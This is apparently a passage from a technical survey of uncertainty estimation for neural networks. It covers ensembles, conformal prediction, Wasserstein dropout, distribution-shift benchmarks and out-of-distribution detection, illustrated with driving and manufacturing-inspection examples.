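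$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m.$$

Suppose five networks estimate the gap that a car would leave when overtaking a cyclist.

| Network | Mean (m) | Variance (m²) | Squared distance from the average mean (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
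| 1 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Average | 1.9 | 0.040 | 0.052 |

The aleatoric variance is 0.040 and the epistemic variance is 0.052, so the total variance is 0.092 and the standard deviation is 0.30 metres. The criterion for overtaking allows the true gap to fall below the predicted lower bound in at most 1 in 1,000 cases. For a Gaussian, that bound lies 3.09 standard deviations below the mean, at 0.96 metres. The car needs a full metre, so it must not overtake. With the aleatoric variance alone, the standard deviation would be 0.20 metres and the bound 1.28 metres, and the car would have overtaken.

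For classifiers, entropy takes the place of variance. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks, and the epistemic part is the difference. If four networks all assign a disc a 0.5 probability of being defective, the total is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If two assign 0.99 and two assign 0.01, the total is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it is epistemic.

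Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but caution that their lead over other methods shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that much of it comes from using $M$ times the computation. Methods that imitate ensembles with less computation often lose the disagreement between members that makes ensembles work. In BatchEnsemble, for example, all members share one weight matrix, which is rescaled for each member by two small vectors. The members are nearly identical, and the ensemble behaves much like a single network.

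### Distance from the training data

Distance-aware networks measure how far an input lies from the training data. The measurement usually takes place in the network's features $h(x)$, the numbers in its last hidden layer. One such method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, fits a Gaussian to the training features of each label and computes the density

$$q(x) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}\bigl(h(x);\, m_c, \Sigma_c\bigr),$$

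where $\pi_c$ is the share of label $c$ in the training data, and $m_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of its features. A low density signals epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the softmax probabilities serves as the aleatoric part.

This works only if unfamiliar inputs also have unfamiliar features, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. For example, a network trained to detect cracks may give an oily disc the same features as a clean one. Distance-aware methods therefore constrain training so that the features of distant inputs stay far apart.

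The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the network's last layer with one that computes a variance $v(x)$, which grows with distance from the training data. It then divides the scores by $\sqrt{1+\lambda v(x)}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, before applying softmax. This acts like a temperature that rises as inputs become less familiar. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SNGP roughly matches the quality of a deep ensemble with little more computation than one pass. They also warn that the reliability of such single-pass methods depends on the network's architecture and training.

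### A record of past errors

Split conformal prediction can go on top of any of these estimators. It needs $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training, and works as follows:

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when the model fits the true answer badly. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability of the true label. For a quantity, it can be $|y-\mu(x)|/\sigma(x)$.
2. Compute the score for each of the $n$ cases and sort the results.
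3. To reach coverage $1-\alpha$, take as $\hat q$ the $k$-th smallest score, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$: $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}$.

With 99 cases and a target of 90%, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\bigl(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

It assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so it lands among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. This bound holds even if the network and its $\sigma$ are wrong, but a poor network produces wide intervals or large sets.

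Only an overestimate of the gap is dangerous for the cyclist, so the engineers can use the score $(\mu(x)-y)/\sigma(x)$ and the lower bound $\mu(x) - \hat q\,\sigma(x)$, where $\hat q$ is taken from recorded errors and replaces the Gaussian factor of 3.09. If large errors were more common than a Gaussian allows and $\hat q$ came out at 4, the bound would drop from 0.96 to 0.69 metres. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 cases, because $k$ exceeds $n$ if there are fewer, and the method then can't give a finite bound. Taking 999 frames from ten overtaking manoeuvres would not meet this requirement, since frames from one manoeuvre are not independent.

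The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. Hofman and colleagues measured coverage for individual images, using datasets in which several people had labelled each image. On microscope images of mouse bone, four conformal methods with a 90% target all reached an average coverage of about 90%, but their prediction sets contained at least 90% of the annotators' votes for only 74% to 79% of the images. Weighted conformal prediction adapts conformal prediction to covariate shift, and conformal risk control extends it to errors that differ in severity.

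### The families compared

| Family | Uncertainty it captures | Extra computation and memory in operation | Retraining | Closed model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature scaling | Mainly aleatoric | Almost none | No | Yes, if it returns probabilities | None |
| Mean and variance outputs | Aleatoric | Almost none | Yes | No | None |
| Evidential network | Both in theory, epistemic part doubtful | Almost none | Yes | No | None |
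| Monte Carlo dropout | Epistemic; both with a variance output | $N$ passes, no extra memory for weights | No, if the network already has dropout | No | None |
| Deep ensemble | Both | $M$ passes and $M$ sets of weights | $M$ training runs | No | None |
| Distance-aware network | Epistemic from distance, aleatoric from softmax | Little | Usually | No | None |
| Split conformal prediction | Total, without a split | Almost none | No, but needs held-out labelled data | Yes | Average coverage, if the data are exchangeable |

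### Wasserstein dropout, an estimator built for a need

In their 2022 paper on Wasserstein dropout, Sicking and colleagues started from the need for a safety system to avoid severely underestimating uncertainty in critical situations, even though these are rare in the data and the data may shift. The standard estimators did not meet this need. Monte Carlo dropout ignores noise that varies from input to input, and variance outputs capture that noise but sometimes fail disastrously.

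Their solution changes only the training loss. For each training example, the sub-networks should spread as widely as the data do. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians measures the mismatch as $(\mu-\mu_y)^2 + (\sigma-\sigma_y)^2$, where $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ describe the data. Since each input usually has only one recorded answer $y$, the method uses $y$ for $\mu_y$ and estimates $\sigma_y^2$ as $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$. The loss becomes

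$$(\mu-y)^2 + \Bigl[\sigma - \sqrt{(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2}\Bigr]^2.$$

If the mean misses by 3 and the sub-networks agree perfectly, the loss is 9 + 9 = 18. With a spread of 4, it is 9 + 1 = 10. For a fixed mean, the loss keeps falling as the spread grows. Training does not reward unlimited spread, because $\mu$ is the average of only a few sub-networks, five in most of the regression experiments, and a wide spread makes that average miss more often.

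Sicking and colleagues compared the method with eight others on 14 regression datasets. To simulate a data shift, they sorted each dataset by its target values or by the main direction of variation in its inputs, split it into chunks, and tested on a chunk left out of training. Their expected calibration error (ECE) adds up the gaps between predicted and observed quantiles, so it can exceed 1.

| Average over 14 datasets (lower is better) | Wasserstein dropout | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
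|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, no shift | 0.501 | 0.788 | 0.515 |
| ECE, shift | 0.763 | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| NLL, no shift | −0.428 | 0.190 | 0.307 |
| NLL, shift | 2.287 | 2.330 | 1,448 |
| Root-mean-square error of the prediction, shift | 0.615 | 0.589 | 0.594 |

The ensemble's NLL of 1,448 comes from a few extreme failures, since its median was similar to that of the other two methods. The worst 1% of predictions confirm this. For these, Sicking and colleagues divided the actual error by the stated standard deviation, a ratio that would average 2.9 for perfect Gaussian estimates. On data held out by target value, it averaged 7.3 for Wasserstein dropout and 87 for the deep ensemble. Wasserstein dropout was designed to limit such failures, although 7.3 is still far from ideal. The comparison left out Monte Carlo dropout, whose NLL under shift was almost as good as that of Wasserstein dropout.

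The team also trained a compact object detector on six sets of traffic images. On the test images of one set, KITTI, the ECE for the position and size of the boxes around objects was 0.433 with Wasserstein dropout and 0.825 with Monte Carlo dropout. On blurred and noisy versions of all six sets, Wasserstein dropout had the lower ECE in 9 of 12 cases. The exceptions were both versions of KITTI, the smallest set, and the noisy version of NuImages. Wasserstein dropout takes longer to train, but in operation it needs as much computation as Monte Carlo dropout, which in this experiment meant 50 passes per image.

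All these numbers come from the group that designed the method, and the regression comparison included no distance-aware network. Wasserstein dropout has not become a standard choice, since it appears in neither Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 timeline of methods nor the probly software's list of estimators. It is still a good example of how engineers can derive a training loss from a requirement.

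### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate in practice

The ensemble formula always yields two numbers, but these are not enough for an engineer who acts on them separately. For instance, the plant might pay for more training images if the epistemic part is large.

In one experiment, Sicking and colleagues trained small networks on a noise-free curve with rapid wiggles. The networks could not fit the wiggles, and the estimators that model noise wrongly counted them as aleatoric uncertainty. A larger network with enough data might have learned them. In real image data, which are sparse and high-dimensional, an engineer usually can't tell whether leftover error is noise or unlearned structure.

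The epistemic part is also hard to estimate from a few networks. If the members' means scatter like draws from a Gaussian, the variance computed from five members has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/4}$, or about 71%. The 0.052 in the cyclist example could easily have been half as large with five other starting points.

Hofman and colleagues tested epistemic uncertainty in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. This task should suit it best, because epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data can reduce. In their experiments on tabular data and small photographs, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. On the tabular data, the best uncertainty-aware methods were calibration methods, which capture only aleatoric uncertainty, and most of the others failed to beat a plain network that chose examples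 at random. They suspect that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between labels, where new examples are informative. They add that the problem may be current estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the principle of using it.

There is some contrary evidence, but it comes from an illustration with a random forest (a model made of many decision trees), not a neural network. The same team fed the model a stream of data and abruptly changed which inputs arrived. The epistemic part rose briefly and then fell as the model learned, while the aleatoric part stayed high because the new region was noisy. This is the intended behaviour.

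It is safer to choose the uncertainty measure according to its use. Total uncertainty suits decisions about abstention, where the cause of a likely error doesn't matter. The epistemic part has better support for recognising unfamiliar inputs, since deep ensembles clearly beat the single network on this task in Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet test. The single network was highly competitive at abstention. A criterion that relies on the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty needs its own test, for example on images that many people have labelled, where their disagreement gives a reference value for the aleatoric part.

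### Software

*A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (Pintz, Sicking and colleagues, 2022) examined 180 code repositories and found 11 that qualified as toolkits. Only one, IBM's Uncertainty Quantification 360, covered methods built into a network, methods added afterwards and methods that correct existing estimates.

Engineers now have a wider choice of estimators. Probly, a Python package that Hofman and colleagues released in 2026, converts existing PyTorch, Flax and scikit-learn models into models with uncertainty estimates. It includes every family in the comparison table, as well as credal sets, which represent epistemic uncertainty as a set of possible probability distributions. The three most similar packages (Torch-Uncertainty, Lightning UQ Box and untangle) lack credal sets. Specialised packages include MAPIE and TorchCP for conformal prediction and netcal for calibration.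 Engineers can use such software to compare several estimators on the same data.

### Three situations

For a finished, closed model, the options depend on what the supplier returns. If it returns probabilities, the engineers can apply temperature scaling by using $\log p_k$ in place of $z_k$, which gives the same result. They can then add split conformal prediction if they have labelled cases from their own plant. If the supplier returns only a label, the output is the same for every disc labelled "sound", so the uncertainty has to come from a separate model of the inputs or from an uncertainty wrapper, which estimates error rates from other facts about the situation. A separate check for unfamiliar images is advisable in either case, because even calibrated probabilities can be high for wrong labels on such images.

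On a small embedded computer, limited time and memory rule out some estimators. Suppose one pass of the brake-disc network takes 0.3 seconds and the line allows 2 seconds per disc. Running five ensemble members one after another takes 1.5 seconds, which is fast enough if the computer can store five sets of weights. Twenty dropout passes take 6 seconds, which is too long. If the engineers restrict dropout to the last layer, the computer runs the rest of the network only once. Twenty samples then take about 0.36 seconds if that layer accounts for 1% of the computation. However, Gillis and Trappenberg report that this shortcut recovers only part of the benefit of full dropout. A distance-aware network is the better candidate if the engineers can retrain. A conformal step adds almost nothing to the running time.

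For a model still in design, a deep ensemble is a sensible reference even if the final product lacks the computing power to run one. It shows what quality is attainable on the application's data, so engineers can measure how much worse each less demanding estimator performs. They should also compare the ensemble with a single larger network that uses the same total computation, since part of an ensemble's advantage comes from extra computation. Sicking and colleagues suggest keeping a version of the network without any estimator to reveal side effects such as lost accuracy. The engineers should set aside labelled data for calibration before training begins. If every candidate still understates the network's worst errors, they can change the training loss.

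## How standard estimators behave on unfamiliar inputs

Saying that an uncertainty estimator "fails" on unfamiliar inputs can mean that its probabilities or intervals are no longer right, that it no longer assigns higher uncertainty to errors than to correct outputs, or that it gives no sign that the inputs are unfamiliar. Studies often merge these failures, but an estimator can have one without the others.

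Suppose the brake-disc plant starts buying castings from a new foundry. The network might make twice as many mistakes as before at every level of stated uncertainty. Its probabilities would then be wrong, but it would still be most likely to make mistakes on the discs with the highest uncertainty. Alternatively, the network might be as accurate on the new discs as on the old ones, with the same low uncertainty. The estimator would not flag the new foundry, but this would do no harm. In a third case, the estimator might give every new disc the same high uncertainty. The engineers would notice that something had changed, but the estimator would no longer help the inspector find the discs the network got wrong.

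Which failure matters depends on the application. A car passing a cyclist needs a correct lower bound on its distance from the cyclist. The plant needs a good ranking and a cut-off that remains valid on unfamiliar inputs. A system that hands control to a human when it leaves its operational design domain has to detect that it has left.

### Why failure is expected far from the data

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $t$. According to a lemma in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), a single linear piece describes the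 network from some value of $t$ onwards. The score for label $k$ is then

$$z_k(tx) = t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k.$$

The gap between the top two scores now grows linearly with $t$, unless both scores grow at the same rate. Softmax turns this growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1. With two labels and a gap of $2t - 1$, the confidence is 0.73 at $t = 1$, 0.993 at $t = 3$ and within $10^{-8}$ of 1 at $t = 10$. Temperature scaling only delays this. With $T = 2$, the confidence at $t = 10$ is still 0.9999. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks almost always behave this way far from the data.

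The result is weaker for images. A pixel has a maximum brightness, so an image can only be a limited distance from the training data, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence can't become arbitrarily high on a bounded range of inputs. Many other measurements have no such cap, and a blood value entered in the wrong unit can be far outside the usual range. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) simulated errors of this kind in the records of intensive-care patients. They multiplied one randomly chosen feature by up to 10,000 and measured how well uncertainty separated the corrupted records from the originals. For most of the networks, the AUROC fell as the factor grew, to well below the 0.5 of random guessing, which means these networks tended to be more certain about the corrupted records than about the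 originals.

Training can change this behaviour. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence* adds an extra class to the network and proves that, for ReLU networks, this class dominates the original ones far from the training data. The proof does not cover inputs close to the training data, so it helps little with an oily brake disc, which looks much like a clean one.

An ensemble helps only where its members disagree, and nothing ensures that they do. Ulmer and colleagues explain that a classifier separates the labels with boundaries that leave large, open-ended areas of high confidence on either side. Ensemble members place these boundaries slightly differently, which widens the uncertain band around each boundary but leaves confidence unchanged in most of the open area. One variant, the anchored ensemble, did better in the corruption test. Its training pulls each member towards its own randomly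 drawn weights, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect that this keeps the members diverse. Anchoring slightly reduced accuracy in predicting deaths.

Training alone also cannot guarantee that a finite prediction interval will be correct outside the range of the data. If a model learns the heating needs of buildings whose windows make up at most 25% of the wall area, it may then have to predict for a building with 40%. Heating needs might keep rising beyond 25% or level off, and the training data fit both possibilities equally well. Any method therefore returns the same interval in both cases, and an interval that is right in one may be wrong in the other. Only an infinitely wide interval is certain to contain the true value. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* that a guarantee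 beyond the range of the data requires information from another source. Engineers can use physical laws or a few labelled measurements from the new conditions, or they can let the system abstain from predicting.

### Whether intervals and probabilities stay right

Lawal and colleagues measured how quickly coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, declines. They trained 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets and used each to produce intervals with a target coverage of 95%. They repeated every run with five random seeds and tuned every method on training data only, as an engineer would have to before deployment.

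Each dataset was split in three ways, with increasing shift between the training and test data. In distribution, training and test cases come from one random split. Under soft shift, on most datasets, a case's chance of entering the training set falls as one physical variable, such as outdoor temperature, rises. The chance is 82% for a case one standard deviation below the average and 18% for a case one standard deviation above it. Under hard shift, the training set stops at a threshold and all the test cases lie beyond it.

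| What the model predicts | Training data under hard shift | Test data under hard shift | Growth of the typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days | 3.6-fold |
| Heating load of buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6-fold |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours | 1.4-fold |
| Water resistance of yachts | Froude number (a measure of speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 70-fold |
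| Wear of a ship's turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14-fold |
| Remaining life of jet engines | One type of fault | The same fault and a new one | 1.4-fold |
| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 | 2-fold |

The methods include Gaussian processes, which base each prediction on how similar a new input is to the training inputs, and several kinds of decision trees. Quantile methods predict the two ends of the interval directly. Interval widths are fractions of the range of true values in the dataset.

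| Method | Coverage, in distribution | Coverage, soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees with a Gaussian output | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
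| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal on boosted trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal on boosted quantile trees | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal on a Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal on boosted quantile trees | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88, only where it answers | 0.36 |

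On in-distribution data, the four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Under hard shift, mean coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. A statistical test found no systematic difference in these methods' rankings (p = 0.63). With only seven datasets, the test could easily have missed a real difference, so the result is not a reason to treat the methods as equally good.

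The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Average coverage across the 11 methods was 0.46 on the five datasets where the test cases lie outside the training range. It was 0.81 on the jet engine and air sensor data, where the test inputs overlap with the training inputs but their relation to the predicted quantity changes. Coverage also tended to fall more where prediction error grew more, with a correlation of 0.74 across all pairs of method and dataset.

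The tree-based methods failed because a decision tree splits inputs at thresholds and predicts the same value for every input beyond the last threshold. For buildings with 40% glazing, the quantile forest predicted a mean heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value it had learned at 25%, while the true mean was 25.4. Among the tree-based methods that always return a prediction, the intervals contained the true heating load for 2% to 4% of these buildings. Conformal prediction did not help because it widens intervals according to past errors, and those errors came from buildings whose heating load was predicted well.

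Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the training data, but how much depends on the engineer's choice of kernel, the formula that measures similarity between inputs. On the ship data, the default kernel gave full coverage, but its intervals were useless because they were twice as wide as the whole range of true values. Tuning replaced that kernel with another, and the coverage of the conformal Gaussian process fell from 1.00 to 0.54. On the building data, the same kind of change raised its coverage from 0.25 to 0.72.

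This is an extreme case of a general result about tuning. Lawal and colleagues scored intervals by their width plus a penalty for each miss, then compared how much tuning improved this score on held-out training data and on test data. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 in distribution, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned version beat the default in 49% of 280 cases. The held-out training cases contain no information about the region where the model has to extrapolate, so an engineer who picks the best performer on them is choosing more or less at random.

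*MVC-Bench* (2026) ranks seven calibration methods on eight models that process medical images together with text. Overall, a method's rank on familiar data only weakly predicted its rank on data from elsewhere, though the strength of this relationship depended on how calibration was measured. For retinopathy, an eye disease, the correlation between the two rankings was near zero or negative for most models. The method that is best calibrated on one clinic's images may therefore do poorly on images from another clinic's camera.

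Weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new inputs, was the only method in Lawal and colleagues' comparison that could abstain, by returning an infinite interval. Under hard shift it abstained on 85% of the test cases on average, and on 98% across the five datasets that required extrapolation. Abstaining was right on those five datasets, but the few finite intervals it returned were not always reliable. On the concrete dataset, it returned finite intervals for 3% of the cases, about eight per run, and only 67% of them contained the true value.

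Much of the abstention under soft shift came from a shortage of data. Reweighting gives a few past cases much of the weight, so a large set may be equivalent to only a handful of equally weighted cases. An ordinary conformal method needs at least 19 past cases to return a finite 95% interval. On the buildings dataset, the weighted set was equivalent to 12 cases, and the method abstained 54% of the time. On the four datasets where it was equivalent to more than 120, the method abstained at most 1% of the time. Using exact weights instead of estimated ones barely changed the abstention rate (28% against 26%).

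The method also can't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking the same. Under hard shift, it covered 0.97 of the jet-engine cases and 0.95 of the air-sensor cases that it answered, but this coverage isn't guaranteed. The air sensor provides an example of such a change. In one run, a deep ensemble covered at least 0.93 of held-out hours from before December, but only 0.77 to 0.84 each month from December to March. Because coverage didn't drop until winter came, a test in November would have given no warning.

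Inputs can also be unfamiliar because they come from a new machine, even under the same conditions. When Lawal and colleagues set the conformal intervals using data from engines that the model had trained on, coverage on new engines dropped by up to 6 percentage points, and by up to 12 in the worst range of remaining life. The intervals were also 10% to 30% narrower, so they would have looked better without a test on new engines.

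Coverage fell much less under mild ("soft") shifts. Only three of the 12 methods had a statistically significant loss after correction for multiple tests, and the largest of these losses was 7 points. Uneven coverage across subgroups was a larger problem, since most methods covered 5 to 10 points less in their worst subgroup than overall. For three datasets, the subgroups are bands of the variable that shifts, so the worst subgroup tends to be the one furthest from the training data.

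This is consistent with earlier work, which also found mixed results. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues measured the calibration of classifiers under increasing artificial corruption. Ulmer and colleagues interpreted the results as suggesting that some models are fairly robust to covariate shift, but cautioned that robustness to artificial corruption does not guarantee robustness on data from hospital patients. Lawal and colleagues' results suggest that the degree of shift matters at least as much as the type of shift. Their evidence is limited for deep learning, because only four of the 12 methods use neural networks, and these have two hidden layers and at most 3,000 training cases. The results therefore don't show how far the coverage of a large vision model would fall.

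*LanePerf* (2025) examines methods that estimate how well a lane detector works on roads without labelled data. Of five existing methods, one of the earliest and simplest did best overall. The paper attributes this to calibration on validation data from the training domain, which overfits the models to that domain. The estimates had the largest errors when the scene changed, smaller errors when the time of day changed, and the smallest when the weather changed. Testing an estimator in rain therefore does not show that it will work on an unfamiliar road layout.

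### Whether errors still get higher uncertainty

In Lawal and colleagues' comparison, the deep ensemble's intervals contained only 60% of true values under hard shift. But the intervals were usually wider where the errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 across datasets.

Multiplying the interval widths by a constant could repair such an estimator, but the right constant is hard to find because it depends on errors in the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a constant fitted to the old data would work there. The tree-based quantile methods had much weaker correlations, of 0.22 to 0.23. Split conformal prediction on boosted trees gives every case the same width, so no constant could make its intervals informative.

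Patel and Jung's LiDAR detectors had a similar problem in rain. The AUROC did not drop much, but the cut-off chosen in clear weather accepted too many wrong detections.

Better evidence on ranking comes from Malinin, Band and colleagues, in *Shifts*, a 2021 collection of industrial data on weather, translation and driving. They built it because most earlier work relied on small-scale tasks, and existing benchmarks for Bayesian deep learning covered only the classification of diabetic retinopathy. Their measure works as follows. A person corrects the predictions one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and the remaining error traces a curve that falls to zero. The area $A$ under the curve is small if the largest errors come first. If the order were random, the remaining error would fall along a straight line from its starting value $E$, and the expected area would be

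$$\int_0^1 rE\,dr = \frac{E}{2},$$

where $r$ is the share of predictions not yet corrected. Dividing the published areas by $E/2$ gives a ratio of 1 for an uninformative estimator and lower values for better ones. Even a perfect ranking can't reach zero.

| Task | Ratio, one model | Ratio, ensemble | AUROC of the ensemble's uncertainty for recognising shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature, in new climates and seasons | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
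| Translation, of informal Reddit posts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Movement of vehicles, in new cities and in rain or snow | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The vehicle models' uncertainty estimates ranked errors well but detected new cities and weather no better than chance. For translation, the estimates detected informal posts fairly well but ranked errors little better than at random, though most translations scored poorly, so a good ranking would have helped less. For temperature, the variance predicted by a single model was almost useless for finding large squared errors, while disagreement among the ten models in an ensemble helped considerably.

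These numbers come from test sets that mix familiar and unfamiliar cases. Only about a fifth of the driving scenes were unfamiliar, so the good ranking may be largely due to the familiar ones. Also, the temperature models are boosted trees, while the driving models are neural networks trained on dry days in Moscow and tested partly in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

The extra computation an ensemble requires doesn't always improve results much. Using five vehicle models instead of one improved the ratio only from 0.50 to 0.48. A single network also did well in the abstention test by Hofman and colleagues, but that test used only familiar images. *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (Kulkarni and Reddy, 2026) compared an ensemble with an evidential network for estimating the direction of nearby vehicles. The ensemble's uncertainty reacted more strongly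 to severe disturbances, while the evidential network ranked its errors slightly more consistently.

A network that ranks cases well in one group can do worse in another. In one of Ulmer and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without emergency patients predicted deaths among them with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. The uncertainty scores barely distinguished emergency patients from the others, so a doctor would have received worse predictions with no visible drop in confidence.

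### Whether unfamiliar inputs stand out

Ulmer and colleagues trained networks to predict deaths in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They left several groups out of training and then tested the networks on them. Besides the emergency patients, these groups included patients of one sex or ethnicity, or with a particular diagnosis such as epilepsy. Only newborns, whose measurements differed most from everyone else's, stood out clearly as unfamiliar. Methods that model how the inputs are distributed, rather than how to label them, also missed most of the groups.

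The team also trained models on records from a hospital in Boston and tested them on records from hospitals elsewhere in the United States, then swapped the two datasets. The datasets hardly overlapped, yet most of the estimators failed to tell them apart reliably. The models still predicted deaths accurately on both datasets. Warning doctors about every patient from a new hospital would therefore have correctly identified unfamiliar data, but the doctors would mostly not have needed the warnings.

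For the temperature forecasts, Malinin and colleagues compared two scores from the same ensemble, its total variance and a measure of disagreement between its members. Disagreement detected unfamiliar climates with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for total variance, but total variance was slightly better at identifying bad forecasts. A system that needs to detect both may have to compute both scores.

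Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not solve the underlying problem. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Detectors based on a classifier's probabilities instead measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign, and detectors based on its internal features measure whether those features are unusual. Both quantities often correlate with unfamiliarity but are not equivalent to it.

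In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them overlapping features. A distance-based detector identified the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.54.

For larger networks, Li and colleagues estimated how much error is unavoidable for any feature-based detector. They trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage real detectors lack. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two sets when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. In many other cases, the features did contain the difference, but a general distance measure obscured it by including irrelevant differences. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions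 that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse for others.

Detectors based on probabilities can reject familiar images and accept unfamiliar ones. A familiar photograph that shows several objects gets an uncertain label, although it comes from the training distribution. These detectors distinguished such photographs from truly unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A striped texture can get a confident label although it belongs to no known class. When Li and colleagues set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images passed, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed across 14 networks and several datasets.

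It might seem better to model the familiar inputs directly and flag those with a low density $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, though, the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)},$$

and $p(x)$ alone does not determine it. Li and colleagues use an example in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian around 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar distribution, so a density check treats them alike. If both kinds of input are equally common, −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar, and 2 is about 7 times more likely to be unfamiliar.

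One objection to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs is that it concerns which model is right. Unlimited familiar data would settle that question and eliminate epistemic uncertainty, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment with three labels and a network with a Bayesian last layer, more training data made detection of unfamiliar inputs worse.

Despite that result, deep ensembles can still help on large datasets. In Hofman and colleagues' test, ensembles trained on ImageNet, itself a large dataset, beat a single network at recognising unfamiliar images. Gillis and Trappenberg rank distance-aware networks among the best methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can get reasonable scores on benchmarks and that training on more data and more classes helps, but one of the largest vision models they tried still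 had more than 5 points of unavoidable error on images close to its familiar classes. They also report that the highest softmax probability, the simplest score, remains competitive with more elaborate ones.

The critique matters less to an engineer who mainly wants to catch errors, because uncertainty about the label is closer to what they need to measure. But if the model confidently gives a dog the wrong label, a score computed from that label's probability will miss the error.

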